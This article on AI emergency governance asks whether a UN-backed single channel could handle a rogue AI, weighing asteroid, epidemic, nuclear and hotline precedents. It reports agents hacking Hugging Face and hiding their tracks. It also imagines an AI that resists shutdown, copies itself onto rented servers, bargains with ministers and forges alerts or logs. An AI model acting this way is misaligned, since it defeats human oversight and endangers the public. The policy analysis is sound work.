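# Could a UN-backed framework serve as the single authorised channel for responding to a rogue AI?

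## What would a single authorised channel be, and who has proposed one?

Under a single authorised channel for rogue AI, governments and AI companies would agree in advance on one body, or one line of communication, to use when an AI system escapes human control. The channel would carry warnings about the system, requests to shut it down, and any messages to the system itself. The United Nations runs no such channel today. The proposal belongs to AI emergency preparedness, the branch of AI governance that deals with what to do after safeguards fail. This branch is small because most AI laws and technical standards aim to prevent that failure.

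### Truby's proposal

Jon Truby, a lawyer who holds the UNESCO chair in AI law and sustainability at the National University of Singapore (NUS), proposed a single authorised channel in a 2026 op-ed for TIME magazine. He asks what happens if a superintelligent AI moves beyond human oversight and the technical safeguards fail. By superintelligent, he means able to outperform any team of humans at reasoning, persuasion, coding and strategy. Nobody is known to have built such a system. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's summary, *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Truby thinks it may seek resources, resist shutdown and protect its own objectives. He adds that humanity has never dealt with an intelligence superior to its own and so cannot count on kind treatment. He also argues that the system would have absorbed a vast amount of human knowledge and would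 probably have anticipated whatever its makers tried next.

Truby proposes a UN-backed framework with four parts. Governments would agree on warning signs and on crisis triggers, which are signs or thresholds that oblige someone to notify others or to act. They would also settle on shutdown measures beforehand and set up a single authorised channel for communication and containment. Containment covers any measure that stops an AI system from running, spreading or acting, such as switching off servers or revoking its access to accounts. Truby bases the case for preparing early on existing principles of international law, including a state's duty to prevent harm across its borders. He also asks who could legitimately speak for humanity if it came to negotiation.

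Truby wants a single channel because he regards fragmented national or corporate reactions as dangerous. The Centre's summary doesn't explain why they would be, but his premises suggest at least two reasons. If the AI is more persuasive than any human, ten governments talking to it separately give it ten chances to find one that will agree to its terms, and only the AI has information from all ten conversations. Uncoordinated shutdowns are also risky, because a country that cuts off the servers on its own territory leaves copies running elsewhere, and those copies may detect that a shutdown is under way. Both arguments depend on the AI being a capable strategist. If it isn't, a fast unilateral shutdown might work better than waiting for agreement.

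Current planning for a rogue AI can fairly be called fragmented. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, from Tom's Hardware, relays an Axios report that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately rehearsing scenarios in which a rogue AI damages financial services, telecommunications, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. According to Axios, the planning also covers how to educate the United States Congress after a major incident. The report is second-hand and does not establish that the companies' plans conflict, but it suggests that each company is preparing separately, with a national legislature in mind.

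### Rogue AI and loss of control

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside its developer's authorisation and that its developer cannot promptly stop or correct. The developer is the company that trains and runs the model. Loss of control happens when the people responsible for a system can no longer direct it or shut it down. A channel needs somebody to notice when this happens and somebody to handle the rogue AI afterwards.

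Everyday usage of "rogue AI" is looser. In March 2026, *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) applied the phrase to the present. By September, Wright (2026) could expect readers of *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* to understand a reference to a "Summer of Rogue AI". Journalists usually mean an AI agent that does something nobody asked for. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

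Suppose a company tells an agent to tidy its files and the agent deletes a customer database. Staff notice within minutes, revoke the agent's password and restore a backup. The agent exceeded its instructions, and the company may well have lost a day's business, but this is not a rogue AI in the strict sense because the company could easily stop it. Foreign governments don't need to be told. Now suppose the agent has copied itself onto machines rented under false names, and each copy restarts any other that goes down. The system will keep running even if the company revokes every password it controls. This is a rogue AI, and its developer needs help from people it can't command.

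Concealment makes these cases harder to tell apart. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI examined the incident in its first thematic brief and, as Wright reports, concluded that agents with a seemingly benign task can form dangerous sub-goals, organise into hierarchies and try to cover their tracks. A system that hides what it is doing may run for days before anybody notices, even if it is easy to stop after that. Whether its developer could "promptly" stop it depends on whether the time is measured from discovery or from the first unauthorised act. An agent that hides well but stops at once when discovered would never count as rogue under the first measure, while the second would include many failures that went unnoticed at first.

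The strict definition is also wider than Truby's in one respect, because it does not require superintelligence. A mediocre system that copies itself efficiently could meet it, much as a computer worm spreads without being intelligent. There would be little point in negotiating with such a system, but its spread would still be a problem for every country with an infected data centre.

### The four functions

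"The channel" covers four jobs, which are easier to tell apart in an imagined case. A developer in California discovers on a Sunday night that copies of its newest model are running on servers in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil that it neither owns nor rents.

Someone has to warn the Irish, Singaporean and Brazilian governments, telling them what the model can do, where the copies appear to be, and what not to touch yet. The warning is useless unless it reaches a point of contact, the named office in a government or company that must answer at any hour. The hour matters because a warning sent on Monday morning in Singapore arrives in the small hours in Dublin.

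**Coordinating containment.** The copies run in data centres that compute providers own or rent out. These providers have to shut down the right machines, preferably in the same minute, because a surviving copy may restart the others. This takes technical knowledge about the model and either the providers' willingness or a legal power to compel them.

**Communicating with the AI.** If one of the copies emails a minister and offers to leave the hospital network alone in exchange for keeping its servers on, somebody must decide whether to reply. Whoever replies needs a mandate, the written authority setting out what a body or envoy may decide, promise or order. Without one, any promise they make is worthless, and a strategically skilled AI would know that.

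**Informing the public.** Card payments have failed in Dublin, and a convincing fake video of the prime minister is urging people to withdraw their savings. Residents need to hear what has happened from a source they can recognise as genuine.

A body that is good at one of these jobs may be bad at another. An international secretariat with a duty officer and a current contact list could give the warning but be unable to switch off a server, while a compute provider could switch off the server in seconds but has no standing to make promises on behalf of any country. The jobs can also interfere with each other. A public announcement of the shutdown also reaches the AI, and an envoy partway through making an offer needs to know if the power is about to be cut. The people doing the four jobs therefore need to stay in touch, but this doesn't mean that one institution should do all four.

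### What earlier proposals would have authorised

The UN came close to proposing the first two functions for itself in 2023. That October, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed outside experts to a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence to recommend how the world should govern the technology. Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in December, listed seven functions that international institutions should perform. The sixth was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response. The experts acknowledged that a rogue AI might escape control, and they argued for a global capacity to monitor, report and respond rapidly. Their models for reporting were the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organization's disease surveillance.

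The interim report described the job of coordinating a response but left the coordinator's powers to be decided later. The experts did not say which body should do the job, or whether "coordinate" meant more than convening people who would each decide for themselves. A coordinator who can only convene has to rely on persuasion if a compute provider refuses to act.

The advisory body's final report, published in September 2024, no longer included emergency response in its recommendations. It called for an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue among governments, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a data framework, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It kept parts of the sixth function in weaker form. The panel could issue reports on emerging risks, and governments could voluntarily use the dialogue to share incidents that had stretched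 or exceeded their agencies' capacity to respond. The advisory body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one at that time. It said member states might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, report, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

Governments took up the panel and the dialogue, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025. The panel's work on the Hugging Face hack is therefore a fair sample of what the UN can now do about a loss of control. The panel published its brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after the hack in July. That is quick for an international scientific body, and the brief is useful for writing better rules, but it would have come too late to warn governments.

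Article 8 of a 2023 draft treaty provided for an emergency hotline. A hotline is a channel in the most basic sense: it lets one party reach another without delay, but the power to act stays with the recipient. It could carry a warning or a request to shut down a data centre, though on its own it does not oblige anyone to comply.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety is a series that brings together Western and Chinese researchers. Scientists at its September 2024 meeting in Venice preferred to start with national authorities. Fortune (2024) reported that their statement warned that losing human control of AI could lead to catastrophe for all of humanity, and that it was signed by three winners of the Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, and a dozen other leading scientists. The signatories wanted each country to have an authority able to detect and respond to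 AI incidents within its territory, and wanted these authorities to then draw up a global contingency plan together. They also called for an international body to bring the authorities together and ensure that states adopted minimum safety measures, such as registering models and reporting incidents.

Under that scheme, national governments would keep the legal power they already have to shut something down. Each authority would know from the plan what the others were going to do. This answers part of Truby's worry about fragmentation without a single channel, because authorities that have rehearsed the same plan can act together even if they communicate through separate channels. The scheme is weak where a country has no competent authority, and a rogue AI that can choose where to run might well choose such a country.

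The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME. Its signatories, including at least the United States and China, would have to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. Neither of the advisory body's reports contained a binding duty with a trigger. But the treaty is designed to act before an emergency, and halting further training would do nothing about a model that had already escaped.

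Other organisations have suggested smaller pieces that the UN could put in place more easily. The Club of Rome, in *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, called for a General Assembly session to discuss, among other things, a global observatory that would track research towards human-level AI and give early warnings. Chatham House suggested that the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. It argues, correctly, that this would be faster than a treaty, which requires diplomatic agreement, because an organisation can use its own procedures as soon as a crisis touches its mandate. But the mandate also limits what those procedures can do, and a protocol from a UN office would bind UN staff much more readily than a compute provider in Virginia.

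Truby again gives the fullest account of how a UN system might run day to day, in a separate op-ed, *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*. He begins with the definition that officials would need in the first hours. He defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that arises from the development, use or malfunction of AI, risks severe harm across borders, and exceeds any single country's capacity to cope. He insists that the definition should also cover cases where AI involvement is only suspected, because the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage and proof might never come.

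AI emergencies in Truby's sense overlap only partly with rogue AI. Criminals who used a model that followed their instructions to bring down several countries' payment systems would cause an AI emergency without a rogue AI. A rogue AI running on rented servers without harming anyone would not be an AI emergency until the risk became severe. If the channel can be used only for such emergencies, it may be unavailable during the early period when a rogue AI is easiest to contain.

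His playbook has five elements. Governments would share a set of triggers and a severity scale. They would name a global coordinator who can convene quickly, with support from technical experts, law enforcement and disaster specialists. Compatible reporting systems would let countries and companies exchange essential information in minutes. Crisis messages would travel by authenticated analogue means such as radio, in case the AI had compromised digital ones. The last element is a list of continuity and containment measures, such as slowing high-risk AI services and switching critical infrastructure to manual control. Each country would also name a 24-hour emergency contact point, review whether its emergency powers cover AI infrastructure, and register trusted senders so that citizens can recognise a real alert.

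His second containment example, manual control, protects the potential victims but leaves the AI running. It keeps a power grid out of the AI's reach, which is very valuable in an emergency, but it does not remove a copy of the AI from a server. The "shutdown measures" in the superintelligence op-ed are more demanding because someone has to reach the machines on which the system runs.

The two op-eds are also in some tension over how much authority the UN would hold. In the emergency playbook, Truby says he is not calling for "a new global super agency". The coordinator convenes, the contact points are national, and governments use powers they already have. A "single authorised channel" sounds stricter. It could mean one place that everybody knows to call, which fits the playbook. It could also mean that nobody else may talk to the AI or try to contain it, which would require states and companies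 to give up a freedom they now have, so someone could accept the first version and still reject the second.

Truby gives several reasons for placing the system in the UN. An AI emergency would not be confined to one alliance, and a UN mechanism would include countries with no advanced AI capacity, give them technical help and reduce duplication among rival coalitions. Truby adds that extraordinary powers over networks used by billions of people would need to be lawful, proportionate and open to review. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, also from NUS, proposes instead that a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies start an international agency without everyone else, because waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis. A coalition can start sooner, but copies of the AI may be running in a country that never joined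 it.

Informing the public gets little attention in these plans, and only Truby's playbook includes a mechanism for it. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats who speaks to the public when false messages flood their feeds as an institutional problem as much as a technical one. Only Truby's superintelligence op-ed covers communicating with the AI. Most of the proposals cover warning, the function that requires the least of governments. In the table, a dash means that the proposal makes no specific provision for that function.

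| Proposal | Warning governments | Coordinating containment | Communicating with the AI | Informing the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN advisory body, interim report (2023) | Monitoring of risks and reporting of incidents | Coordinated emergency response, with no stated powers | – | – |
| UN advisory body, final report (2024) | Panel reports; voluntary sharing of incidents | – | – | – |
| Hotline in Article 8 of the 2023 draft treaty | Direct line between parties | Could carry a request, with no power to enforce it | – | – |
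| Scientists' statement (2024) | Incident reporting through national authorities | Global contingency plan, which national authorities would carry out | – | – |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in TIME | – | Duty on signatories to halt unsafe training before control is lost | – | – |
| Observatory proposed by the Club of Rome | Early warnings | – | – | – |
| UN incident protocols suggested by Chatham House | Possible subject of a protocol | Possible subject of a protocol | – | – |
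| Emergency playbook by Truby | Triggers, rapid reporting, round-the-clock contact points | Convening coordinator; slower AI services and manual control | – | Authenticated radio messages and registered senders |
| Truby's single channel, as summarised by the NUS Centre for International Law | Agreed warning signs and crisis triggers | Shutdown measures through the one channel | Yes, through the one channel | – |

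## Have comparable international emergency channels worked?

No country or company has used an international channel against a rogue AI, so evidence about whether one could work has to come from other emergencies. Governments have set up standing systems for asteroids, epidemics, nuclear accidents and military crises, and real events have tested all of them. These systems have been better at warning governments than at supporting the response that follows. None lets an international official order a country to act. Warnings have also tended to come late when the government that held the information had something to lose by sharing it.

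### Asteroids and the 2024 YR4 alert

The closest precedent for Truby's single channel is the UN-backed system for asteroids, run by two groups that both date from 2014. In the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), observatories, space agencies and independent astronomers search for asteroids and calculate their orbits. The space agencies in the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) would work out how to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth.

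The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) have a slight legal basis. The UN General Assembly's resolution *International cooperation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (2013) "welcomes with satisfaction", in one of its 30 paragraphs, the recommendations on asteroids that the Assembly's outer space committee had endorsed. There is no treaty, and IAWN members sign only a statement of intent. The Outer Space Institute, a Canadian research network, describes SMPAG as an advisory group that makes non-binding decisions by consensus. It thinks this informality suits space agencies whose governments might otherwise be hostile to each other. NASA, the Institute of Astronomy in Moscow and China's national observatories all attended IAWN's meeting of 4 February 2025, which supports this view.

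The system has a numerical trigger, so nobody has to declare an emergency. If an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth, IAWN notifies SMPAG and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), which informs all member states. UNOOSA's *Near-Earth Objects and Planetary Defence* (2023) gives a higher threshold for SMPAG, which starts to assess deflection missions if the object is larger than about 50 metres and has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting within 50 years. SMPAG then offers its options to member states, which decide for themselves.

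A telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was officially designated 12 hours later, and that the centres that monitor impact risks soon identified a possible collision on 22 December 2032. The probability passed 1 per cent on 27 January 2025, and IAWN issued its first formal notice two days later. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of impact at 1.3 per cent and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres. Blast damage could reach 50 kilometres from the impact site. The possible sites lay along a corridor from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia.

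The probability of impact peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February and was below 1 per cent by 21 February. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear, with the probability down to 0.004 per cent. A small chance remained that the asteroid would hit the Moon, until NASA (2026) ruled it out after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026.

The asteroid did not change course during this time. Astronomers start with a wide band of possible positions and narrow it as observations come in. While Earth is still inside, it takes up a growing share of the band, so the probability of impact rises. Once the band no longer includes Earth, the probability collapses. IAWN had told governments in its first notice that the probability might rise to a couple of tens of per cent but would more likely fall back below the threshold. Officials who have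 read that warning are less likely to think someone made a mistake when the probability more than doubles and then drops to almost nothing.

The single notice was based on several independent calculations. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that NASA's orbit centre, its European Space Agency counterpart and a third service, NEODyS, each computed the probability. IAWN's steering committee began to coordinate the notice once all three agreed that the figure had passed 1 per cent. According to the minutes in IAWN (2025), this duplication lets the centres compare results to see how much depends on software and assumptions, and allows the work to continue if one centre goes offline.

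The observers took the same approach. By mid-February the asteroid was so faint that only large telescopes could see it. Micheli and colleagues describe how IAWN got observatories to share their schedules, which reduced wasted effort but kept enough overlap for independent checks. Observations from the second half of February then showed that the asteroid posed no significant risk. IAWN therefore gave governments one official warning based on several independent sources, and an AI channel could borrow that design.

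The channel was not exclusive either. IAWN asked its members to explain their own work to the press but not to speak for other members or speculate beyond the network's responsibilities. NASA and the European Space Agency published their first web pages on the asteroid at the same time. Nobody stopped national agencies or universities from saying what they liked. This resembles the weaker reading of Truby's proposal, in which everybody knows the one place to use, and it seems to have been enough.

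The 2025 alert did not test deflection. SMPAG decided that it was too early to act, partly because estimates of the asteroid's size ranged from below the 50-metre threshold to above it. Its members had been meeting weekly since August 2024 to practise planning a response to a fictional asteroid, and the real one interrupted that exercise. But Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026), in *Enabling planetary defense*, call what the public saw "the activation of a plan to make a plan". They point out that several countries have relevant capabilities, none has a clear mandate to use them, and nobody can enforce SMPAG's recommendations.

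Deflection would also have divided governments in a way that observation did not, because a mission that only partly succeeds could move the impact from one country to another. SMPAG (2021), in a summary of its legal working group's views, concludes that no state has to help others in any particular way, but that a state whose spacecraft redirected an asteroid onto someone else's territory would ordinarily be liable for the damage. The experts read the 1963 test ban treaty as prohibiting a nuclear explosion in space even to stop an asteroid, though an extreme emergency might excuse one. They stress that many of their conclusions are tentative because there is so little past practice. There is also little past practice in containing an AI on foreign servers, where a clumsy attempt might also push the danger into another country.

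### Epidemics and January 2020

Epidemic warnings rest on much firmer law. The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, bind nearly every country, and governments adopted the current version in 2005. According to a Council of the European Union document, Article 6 requires a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing any event on its territory that may be an international public health emergency. The government does this through a national focal point, the kind of contact an AI channel would need. The 24 hours begin only after officials have assessed the event, and an annex allows them 48 hours to assess urgent reports. A government could therefore take three days from first hearing of an outbreak and still follow the rules.

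Officials decide whether to notify WHO using a decision instrument, a flow chart that covers whether the event has a serious effect on public health, is unusual or unexpected, is likely to spread across borders, and is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The government must notify WHO if at least two of these are true, and must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. It does not have to confirm the cause first, which could take weeks. Truby wants the same leniency for AI emergencies, so that suspected AI involvement would be enough.

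WHO can also act on press reports and other unofficial sources. It then asks the government concerned to confirm them, and the government has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. Only WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", after hearing from a committee of outside experts. WHO explains that it then recommends health measures to its member states, but it cannot order them to close an airport or keep one open.

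The coronavirus tested each of these steps. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China learned of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a statement on the city health commission's website, rather than from a notification by the Chinese authorities. WHO asked the authorities for details on 1 January 2020 and received them on 3 January, later than the 24-hour rule allows.

The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and advised that the outbreak was not yet an international emergency. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) lists exported cases in South Korea, Japan, Thailand and Singapore at that point. It also records that members agreed the situation was urgent and wanted to reconvene within days. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020) records that they met again on 30 January for about five hours, and the Director-General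 declared an emergency that day. By then there were 83 cases in 18 countries outside China, and the virus had spread between people in three of them, according to WHO figures in ABLE India's *WHO declares the new coronavirus outbreak a public health emergency*.

An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought that the outbreak had probably met the criteria at the first meeting. The procedure allowed the committee to declare an emergency then, so the week's delay was a failure of judgement. The delay probably did less harm than the way governments reacted to the declaration. The same panel called February 2020 a lost month because so many governments waited to see what would happen. Others went further than WHO had advised. The committee recommended no restrictions on travel or trade, but the United States announced a ban on most foreign travellers from China the next day.

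WHO also had to keep China's cooperation. It needed data, samples and access from a government that it could not compel, and it might have lost all three by publicly accusing that government. The committee asked people to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China", according to the text reproduced by UNFPA China, the local office of the UN Population Fund. A UN body that depended on an AI developer for technical information would be similarly tempted to soften its public statements about that developer.

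After the pandemic, governments submitted more than 300 proposals to change the regulations. In June 2024 they adopted a much shorter set of amendments, which took effect in most countries on 19 September 2025. One change adds a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency". Another requires each country to have a national authority that coordinates its work under the regulations. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, says the amendments give WHO no new powers.

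Countries may reject amendments, and the United States rejected these in July 2025. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) notes that an earlier set, from 2022, does not apply to the states that rejected it, so different versions of the rules now bind different countries. Even after a pandemic that killed millions, governments were willing to improve the alert system but not to let WHO give orders. They therefore seem unlikely to give a UN office command over data centres after a smaller AI incident, or before any serious incident.

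### Nuclear accidents from Chernobyl to Fukushima

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours. Workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms on the morning of 28 April, and Swedish officials worked out that the contamination had come from the east. Moscow made a short public announcement that evening, more than two and a half days after the explosion.

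Governments acted quickly after the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986. Experts met in Vienna in July and August to draft two treaties, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and the other on assistance. The General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October and the assistance convention the following February.

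Public alarm and preparation both explain much of this speed. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and on mutual assistance in 1984 and 1985, so the drafters had text to work from. The notification convention also needed acceptance by only three states to take effect. It might have taken years if every nuclear power had needed to ratify it. Somebody should likewise draft an AI agreement before a disaster, because political will may last only a few months.

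The notification convention covers accidents that release, or may release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect another state's safety. The country where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, the states that may be affected, but the convention sets no deadline in hours. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident and then keep supplying information that helps others protect people. Each party names a point of contact available around the clock, and the IAEA keeps its own. Governments may report accidents with nuclear weapons but are not required to.

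The assistance convention lets a country ask for help and requires the countries it asks to say promptly whether they can help. The country in trouble normally directs the work on its own territory. The IAEA cannot send in a team uninvited, order a reactor shut down or declare an international nuclear emergency that obliges states to act. The seven-level scale for rating accidents does not give it these powers, because each country rates its own accidents.

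Fukushima was a much fairer test of the conventions than Chernobyl, which happened before they existed. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and cut power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The IAEA's emergency centre learned of the earthquake from the agency's seismic safety centre within about an hour and a half. It contacted Japan and was passing on Japanese information about the plant the same day. Nobody had to infer the accident from fallout in another country, so by that measure the notification system had improved greatly in 25 years.

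Later information was less satisfactory. Japan first rated the accident at level 4, then raised it to level 5 on 18 March and to level 7, the maximum, on 12 April. These revisions partly reflected real uncertainty, because operators had lost instruments and could not see into the reactors. But other governments needed to advise their citizens in Japan immediately. A week into the crisis, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo to press for better information. At that time the agency's job was mainly to verify and pass on what Japan told it, and it did not publish its own forecast of how the accident might develop.

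During the 2011 Fukushima accident, governments made their own forecasts. Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant and told those between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. On 16 March the United States told its citizens to leave the area within 50 miles (about 80 kilometres). The two friendly governments gave very different advice about the same reactors, even though an official channel existed and was working. After the accident, IAEA member states asked the agency to provide analysis and likely scenarios in future emergencies, in addition to relaying messages. An AI channel would need that ability from the beginning. If it could only forward the developer's account of what the AI was doing, governments would soon turn to their own intelligence services.

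### Hotlines between leaders

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to send, decode and translate. Nikita Khrushchev had his final acceptance of the settlement read out on Moscow radio to save time. On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link that did not involve the UN, and it went into service on 30 August. The link was a pair of teleprinters, because written text leaves less room than speech for mistranslation or a rash remark. Each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

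Leaders first used the Washington-Moscow hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages over the following days. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* on 8 June, Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that aircraft from the US fleet were flying towards the ship to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have mistaken the flights for the start of an American intervention. The hotline was meant to clear up this kind of misunderstanding, though nobody can prove that it prevented a clash.

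The original memorandum did not oblige either side to report anything. In 1971 the two governments added an agreement close to what a rogue AI would require. Each had to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons and create a risk of war. It also had to make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. They would use the hotline for urgent messages. The rivals accepted a duty to warn each other because each feared that the other would mistake an accident for an attack. A government whose military AI had escaped could have the same reason to warn its rivals.

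The lines between the United States and China have a poorer record. When a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island on 1 April 2001, American diplomats spent hours calling Chinese officials who did not answer. In 2008 the two countries agreed on a direct telephone link between their defence ministries. In August 2022 China suspended several military channels in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon off the American coast on 4 February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart over the secure line. China declined, and its defence ministry later said that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two presidents agreed to resume high-level military contacts in November 2023.

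The 2023 call failed for political rather than technical reasons. Beijing treated a conversation as a favour it could withhold to show displeasure, whereas Washington wanted a safety device that worked regardless of the political mood. Chinese officials also worry that a dependable hotline would encourage bolder American naval and air operations near the Chinese coast, because the risk of escalation would seem smaller. This is a real objection to crisis channels in general, and AI developers might likewise take more risks if they expected the UN to help clean up. But if humans lost control of an AI, a refused call would waste hours that both countries might need, whoever was to blame.

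### How the systems compare

| System | Legal basis | Who must notify whom, and how fast | Who declares an emergency | What the body can order | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | UN-endorsed recommendations, no treaty | IAWN notifies SMPAG and UNOOSA above a 1% impact probability and a size of 10 metres; UNOOSA informs states | Nobody; the threshold triggers the notice | Nothing | 2024 YR4: notice on 29 January 2025, two days after the probability crossed 1%; peak of 3.1%; deflection untested |
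| Epidemics | Binding International Health Regulations | A state notifies WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event | WHO's Director-General, after expert advice | Nothing; WHO recommends measures | Coronavirus: no declaration on 23 January 2020, declaration on 30 January; many governments waited or ignored the advice |
| Nuclear accidents | Two binding conventions of 1986 | The accident state notifies affected states and the IAEA "forthwith" | Nobody internationally; each country rates its own accident | Nothing; help comes on request | Fukushima, March 2011: contact on the first day, poor information afterwards |
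| Moscow–Washington hotline | Memorandum of 1963, with a duty to notify from 1971 | Each side immediately reports an unauthorised nuclear incident to the other | Nobody; either leader can send a message | Nothing | Six-Day War, June 1967: about 20 messages |
| US–China military lines | Bilateral arrangements, including the 2008 defence telephone link | No general duty to answer a crisis call | Nobody; either side can request a call | Nothing | Balloon incident, February 2023: Beijing declined the call |

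Of the channels in the table, the asteroid network gave the smoothest warning, although it has no treaty behind it. The health regulations have binding duties and a formal declaration, yet governments still disagreed about what to do. This is only weak evidence against the view that legal force matters most, because asteroids are an easier problem and the network's result rests on a single alert that ended well. Still, it is fair to say that a treaty would not make up for missing information or unwilling participants.

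### Which of these advantages a rogue AI would remove

Asteroid warnings rely on measurements that anyone can check. An observatory in China can photograph the same object as one in Arizona, and the orbit calculation follows from known physics. With a rogue AI, most of the evidence would be in one developer's logs and the records of a few compute providers. Rival governments would have no independent observations to check it against, and the AI may have altered the logs. Several bodies have proposed thresholds for dangerous AI, but none is based on a physical quantity comparable to an impact probability. The disease instrument may be a more realistic model, since it requires officials to make a judgement from limited facts, though that can be difficult, as it was with COVID-19 in January 2020.

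The most serious difference between these precedents and Truby's case is that a capable rogue AI might react to the warning. IAWN could publish its figures, discuss its telescope schedule and announce when it would next issue a notice, because an asteroid cannot respond. Viruses evolve, but neither they nor a damaged reactor can read messages from WHO or the Japanese regulator, or forge them. A rogue AI might do both. It could send false alarms until officials stopped trusting the channel, or imitate a point of contact and ask a provider to leave the servers on. This weakens every comparison that depends on openness, which was one of the asteroid network's main strengths.

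Human rivalry would also persist. It mattered little in the asteroid case only because nobody had to decide where to push the asteroid. A developer that described its model in enough detail for others to contain it would be giving valuable secrets to competitors and possibly to foreign militaries. The 1971 agreement gives some grounds for hope, since the two nuclear powers shared enough to avoid a war without sharing their weapon designs. But their notices could be short, while a government trying to find copies of an AI on its own networks may need to know a good deal about how the system works.

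Fear of blame may also discourage warnings. Nobody caused 2024 YR4, and SMPAG's legal experts thought that a careful warning given in good faith would carry no liability under international law even if it proved wrong, though national courts might disagree. The astronomers could report a 1.3 per cent risk without fear of losing their telescopes. At Chernobyl, the government that had a duty to warn others was also responsible for the reactor, and it kept quiet.

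A country can suffer for reporting an outbreak even when it is not at fault. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at finding variants. An AI developer would be in a worse position, since it built the system that escaped. Reporting could bring lawsuits, a regulator's order and a fall in the company's value before anyone had confirmed the danger was real.

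An AI emergency would also leave less time. IAWN took two days to issue its notice about a possible impact, but the impact was almost eight years away, so the delay did no harm. Waiting a week to reconvene seemed acceptable to WHO's committee only because its members misjudged how far the virus had already spread. Fukushima is closer to the pace of an AI emergency. Formal contact worked on the first day, but governments had to decide on evacuations before the IAEA could tell them much. Software can copy itself in minutes, so any process that waits for three independent calculations, or for a committee to fly in, would have to come after the first warning.

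Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. Governments could protect developers from penalties for prompt reporting, much as aviation regulators protect pilots who report certain mistakes, while still holding them liable for the underlying failure. They could give outside experts access to a model before anything goes wrong, so that the experts could check a warning independently, roughly as a second telescope checks an asteroid sighting. Rehearsals cost little, and SMPAG's weekly meetings about an imaginary asteroid are a sensible example to copy. Much of this would make the warning function workable without giving the UN new powers.

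A rogue AI, unlike a passive hazard, could act against the people responding to it, and no safeguard would fully solve that problem. Better authentication and offline backups would help against forged messages, but officials would still have to assume that the AI might learn about their plans. The precedents offer even less guidance on communicating with the AI. Hotlines connect leaders who know whom they are talking to and who can be held to what they say, and astronomers' protocols for answering extraterrestrial intelligence have never been tested in a real case.

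## What would trigger it, and would the incidents of 2026 have done so?

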